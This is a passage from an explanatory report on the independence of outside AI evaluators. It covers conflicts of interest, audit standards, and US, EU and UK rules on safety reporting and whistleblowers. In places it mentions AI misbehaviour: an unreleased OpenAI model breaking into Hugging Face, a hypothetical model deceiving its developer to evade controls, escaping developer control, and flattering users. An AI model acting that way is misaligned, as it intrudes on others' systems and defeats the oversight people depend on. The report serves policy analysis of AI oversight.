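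Another METR researcher left OpenAI and later worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous four years as relevant.

AEF-1 also does not expressly prevent a rival from controlling an evaluator, although the evaluator would have to disclose the rival's stake. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an embedded evaluator the following year. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and any bias might make Goodfire too harsh on OpenAI. When American heart associations write medical guidelines, they let a panel member with ties to a competitor join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

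These cases show that readers can't rely on a completed checklist to reveal every tie they might want to know about. None of them shows that a conflict changed an evaluator's findings.

### Do evaluators share one intellectual movement?

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism. This movement tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and its donors have given large sums to AI safety research.

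In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's members grew with money from this movement and share board members and advisers. For example, one METR board member was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman is not neutral, and dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims". But METR itself has disclosed, in a passage Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

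Social ties are a good reason for some staff to step aside from particular evaluations. The argument that donor funding makes evaluators favour AI companies is weaker. Donors who fear an AI catastrophe have little reason to want reassuring reports, unless they also own shares in AI companies. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets donors keep such stakes undisclosed. But METR's recent reviews of Anthropic have been harsher than a captured evaluator would probably write.

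Shared blind spots are a bigger worry than favouritism. Evaluators with similar backgrounds may all test carefully for a model that deceives its developer but overlook harm to vulnerable users. If two groups of these evaluators agree, the second group's result adds less evidence than the same result from a group with different assumptions. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

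### Would the proposed standards change who selects and pays?

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, September 2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out five conditions. Evaluators should be independent of the company they evaluate, with no ownership ties, no other significant business with it and no pay that depends on their findings. The company should use several groups with different views and expertise. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to its board and publish their findings after a time-limited redaction process. They should be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. They should also have the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments.

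The letter goes further than AEF-1 in protecting evaluators who publish unflattering results. But it leaves the choice of evaluator to the company, and it calls for secure funding without naming who should provide it. The signatories come from more than one camp and include Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts very rapid AI progress, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League.

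Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, focus on how much confidence an audit can justify. They define four AI Assurance Levels:

- **AAL-1** is the best current practice as of January 2026. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system.
- **AAL-2** requires more access to private information and less reliance on the company's statements. Auditors also look at risks across the whole company.
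- **AAL-3** requires auditors to take still less on trust. It is not yet feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The levels would help readers distinguish verdicts based only on the company's own report from verdicts based on interviews and raw data.

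A high level wouldn't guarantee independence, since a developer could give deep access to an auditor it had chosen for being lenient. Brundage and colleagues address this separately by proposing standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for auditors, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, much like the body that the 2002 accounting law created.

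The Frontier Model Forum divides outside assessments into three types by purpose. In a confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's work by rerunning tests, reviewing the methods or examining the reasoning from results to conclusions. In a robustness assessment, the assessor tests the same safety claim with different methods. In supplementation, outside experts help the developer carry out its own assessment.

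These categories are useful because "tested with outside experts" could describe any of them. Supplementation may improve a test, but it is much weaker evidence that the developer's claim is true, because the experts are working on the developer's own assessment. The Forum allows company staff to do some robustness assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the internal testing team. In its account, the developer decides when to bring in an assessor and how thorough the work should be.

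| Proposal | Would it change who selects? | Would it change who pays? |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | No | No, but it rules out financial control by the developer |
| September 2026 letter | No, but it calls for several evaluators | It bars pay that depends on findings and calls for secure funding |
| AI Assurance Levels | Not by themselves; the paper also wants to stop auditor shopping | Not by themselves; the paper calls for work on alternatives |
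| Frontier Model Forum's types | No | No |
| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | It could, if the clearinghouse also assigned evaluators | Yes |

The Federation's proposed clearinghouse, an independent body that would accredit and fund evaluators, comes closest to the Gujarat reform. If it also assigned evaluators to developers and paid a second group to recheck some of their results, it would reproduce most of what Duflo and colleagues tested. Another funding plan, published by Tech Policy Press and modelled on Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, would set up trusted assessors before a disaster makes them necessary.

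Paying auditors for accuracy would be the hardest part to copy. In Gujarat, a second visit could show whether the first reading was right. A second group of AI evaluators could rerun a refusal test or a hacking exercise, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model might secretly work against its developer. Rewarding evaluators for agreeing with each other there could discourage one that spots a problem the others missed.

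### Scarce experts, security and delay

Random assignment needs several qualified candidates. The Gujarat study had 42 audit firms working across its plants in the year it began. There are far fewer AI evaluators, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that few people can both draw out a model's abilities and judge the results in a field such as biology. For some dangers, there might be only one or two candidates to draw from. Strict rules about evaluators' past jobs would shrink the pool further.

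Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or subcontract work they lack the skills for. An outside body could also help when only one evaluator is suitable, because the developer could no longer drop that evaluator after a harsh report. Under a rule like the heart associations', an evaluator's staff member who recently worked at OpenAI could explain how the company's systems work, while colleagues decide the conclusions.

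Developers also worry that outsiders could leak a model or the methods behind it. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) examines this risk and ways to reduce it. Random assignment would add to the worry, since a developer couldn't simply refuse an evaluator whose security it distrusted. One solution is to check every candidate's security before the draw. Another is to let evaluators read the most sensitive material only on the company's premises. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes secure hardware that would let them study a model's internal computations without seeing its weights. Confidentiality agreements would still be necessary, because hardware can't protect what evaluators learn by talking to staff.

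A thorough assessment can take months, and developers may release a new model before it is finished, so delay is a reasonable concern. But evaluators don't have to start from scratch for every release. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, with extra reviews after a major release or serious incident. Audit findings would expire when the assumptions behind them no longer held.

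Longer assignments would also save time. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn a client's business, as they certainly would at a large AI company. But evaluators who spend years with the same staff may become reluctant to embarrass them. A fixed term of two or three years, which the developer could not end early or renew, would give evaluators time to learn the company without giving them a reason to seek its favor.

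## What do laws and government agreements now require?

Most outside checks on AI developers depend on the developer's consent. California and the European Union now require some safety reporting, and New York will start on January 1, 2027. The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary promises.

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much third-party evaluators were involved. They can publish this summary in a system card.

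The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A model must be able to contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon such as a pathogen, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Developers therefore don't have to report tests of whether a model flatters users or gives bad medical advice.

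Because of this deadline, a large developer can no longer legally publish the model card for a new frontier model weeks after release, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the law requires only summaries, with no minimum level of detail about items, graders, elicitation or the number of runs. The 2025 reports that left out example questions and a full account of elicitation could probably still comply.

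SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban on misleading statements could cover accurate wording, such as Anthropic's "less than a factor of 2" for an estimate just below 2. However, the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Because of this exemption, and because Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, the state might well lose such a case.

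Only California's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion a year, so the publicity would probably hurt more than the fine.

A developer can face the same penalty for breaking its own framework. This gives published thresholds some legal force but also gives developers a reason to keep them vague. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't have to disclose whether it already knew how its latest model would score.

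### What California's officials can see

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The state could learn from these summaries about models that no system card covers, such as Anthropic's unreleased Model 2.

But the office receives only the developer's summary, not a complete file like the one the US drug regulator gets. The law gives the office no express power to demand the underlying data or to stop the developer from using a model. The public can't get the California summaries, because the law exempts them from public records requests.

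Developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days, but few of the incidents they have disclosed would clearly count. Most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. An unreleased OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face would probably have qualified only if the model had also deceived OpenAI to get around the company's controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

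In the documents they publish, developers can redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety. They must keep the unredacted text for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information they removed and why. This helps readers notice redactions, but it doesn't help them notice evidence the developer never included.

### New York's RAISE Act

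Amendments to New York's RAISE Act bring it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Governor Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter in a few places. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of 15 days. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for violations after the first. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services must agree to any alternative schedule for the confidential summaries, and it can share the summaries with other government bodies.

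The office's power to make rules could matter most. It may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency. It could perhaps use this power to ask developers for the number of items in each test, the grader's error rate and the number of runs, none of which the act mentions.

New York's RAISE Act doesn't require third-party audits or protect whistleblowers, though earlier drafts included both provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

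### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act is binding. A code released in July 2025 explains how to comply with it, but the code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The European Commission says that the code's safety chapter concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets its legal duties, which apply whether or not it signs.

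Signatories give regulators much more than the two US states require. According to the law firm BCLP, they must send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before placing the model on the market. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires the report to describe how the developer scored its tests and elicited the model's abilities. The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more.

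Random samples prevent a developer from showing only its best examples, but five samples can easily miss grading errors. If a grader misjudged 5% of the answers in a test, five random samples would include at least one of those answers only about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). The rule's value will depend on how often the AI Office asks for a larger sample. The public sees less, since signatories publish summaries only where these are necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

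According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a reference article, the code also requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models, unless they can't find qualified evaluators or can show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Similarity depends partly on benchmark scores, so a developer might use those scores to avoid an outside check on its other test results. The developer also appoints the evaluator, so it could still choose a lenient one.

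Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the developer supplies misleading information in reply to a formal request or refuses access to a model the Commission wants to evaluate. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the limit would be $600 million.

| Question | California | New York, from 2027 | EU |
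|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer report its tests? | Yes, in a public summary | Yes, in a public summary | Yes, in detail to the AI Office under the code |
| Can it be fined for a misleading claim? | Yes, up to $1 million | Yes, up to $1 million, then $3 million | Yes, for misleading answers to formal requests |
| Must an outsider check? | No | No | Yes under the code, with two exemptions |
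| Who sees unpublished evidence? | A state office, in summary and on internal use only | A state office, in summary and on internal use only | The AI Office |

### The White House Accord

The main federal agreement is an accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the audits are to be independent.

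All of this is voluntary. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented the accord as a sign that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

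On December 3, officials and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which calls the accord "nonbinding". The companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Board reviews also have a January date, Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

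Companies have promised to meet these dates but are not legally required to. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force overseeing the accord has no statutory authority.

Oddly, the deadline for the companies to hire auditors falls a month before the deadline for the control standards. Until the standards are ready, an auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules, but not whether those rules meet the agreed minimum. The companies will also hire the auditors themselves, as Gujarat's factories did before the reform.

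The accord could still have an indirect legal effect. A large developer that falsely announced that an independent auditor had approved its safeguards might break California's rule on misleading statements. The Department of Justice (2026) has issued guidance for prosecutors judging compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI. Good auditing might help a company under investigation, but the guidance doesn't create a general duty to hire an auditor.

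### Three proposals in Congress

Three major proposals from members of Congress would go further, though none is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. In principle, all three would let the government both examine a model and act on what it finds, which neither California nor New York does.

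Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The regulator could block a dangerous model, but without a standard to cite, it might struggle to justify blocking one whose developer presented reassuring results.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. This comes closest to how the US approves drugs, because a developer with weak evidence would have to wait. But the rule applies at release, so it could come too late for an unreleased model like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

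The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators could presumably see tests that a developer would otherwise leave out of its reports, and the developer couldn't replace them with a friendlier firm. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of the measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, by which time developers will probably have replaced their current models several times.

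Oversight requires both access to the evidence and the power to act on it. A regulator that can block a model but sees only the developer's summary may approve it for the wrong reasons. A developer may also go ahead with a bad release if its internal evaluators can't stop it.

### A parliamentary committee asks for METR's report

Without such powers, even a national parliament may have to rely on a company's goodwill. On November 27, 2026, the UK House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report on how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

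Anthropic refused on December 4. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote in a letter to the committee, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions and considers them serious.

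The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day. Byrne (2026) accepted that there is a case for not publishing sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still share it with the committee in confidence. He wrote that members need evidence to judge the risks to the country, and that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

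Byrne has the better argument on this point. White's reason for secrecy is that rivals could use the information, but a confidential copy would go only to members of parliament. Leaks are a reasonable worry, but Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting members read the report on its premises. Technical staff at a body such as the UK AI Security Institute might learn more from the evidence than politicians would.

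Neither letter mentions a legal duty to hand over the report. Anthropic had a similar choice in September and declined to submit its latest model to the institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

### Employees who dispute a safety claim

Sometimes only employees know that a developer's report is wrong. Suppose a researcher sees a company run a bioweapons test five times and publish only the most reassuring result. No outsider could tell from the system card, and an auditor might not know to ask about the other runs.

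SB 53 protects this researcher in some circumstances. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the information shows such a danger or violation. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and give monthly updates to the person who used it.

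SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who notices that someone has switched off a safety monitor would have to rely on California's older, more general whistleblower law. SB 53 also protects only reports made to certain recipients, which don't include journalists or outside evaluators, so a safety researcher who spoke to METR or Transluce instead of the attorney general might lose this protection.

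Whether the law covers a complaint also depends on what the test measures. The researcher in the example could reasonably believe that the company had made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The law probably wouldn't cover the same complaint about a test of flattery.

In court, the employee must first show that reporting the problem more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps employees because the company holds most of the records about why it dismissed someone.

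These rules would matter in the dispute over the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026. To use SB 53, a researcher would need to have held a covered role and made a protected report, and would have to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed the researcher for another reason alone.

From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly report with anonymised information about the employee disclosures the office has reviewed. The report should give the public a first idea of how often AI companies' safety staff dispute their employers' claims.
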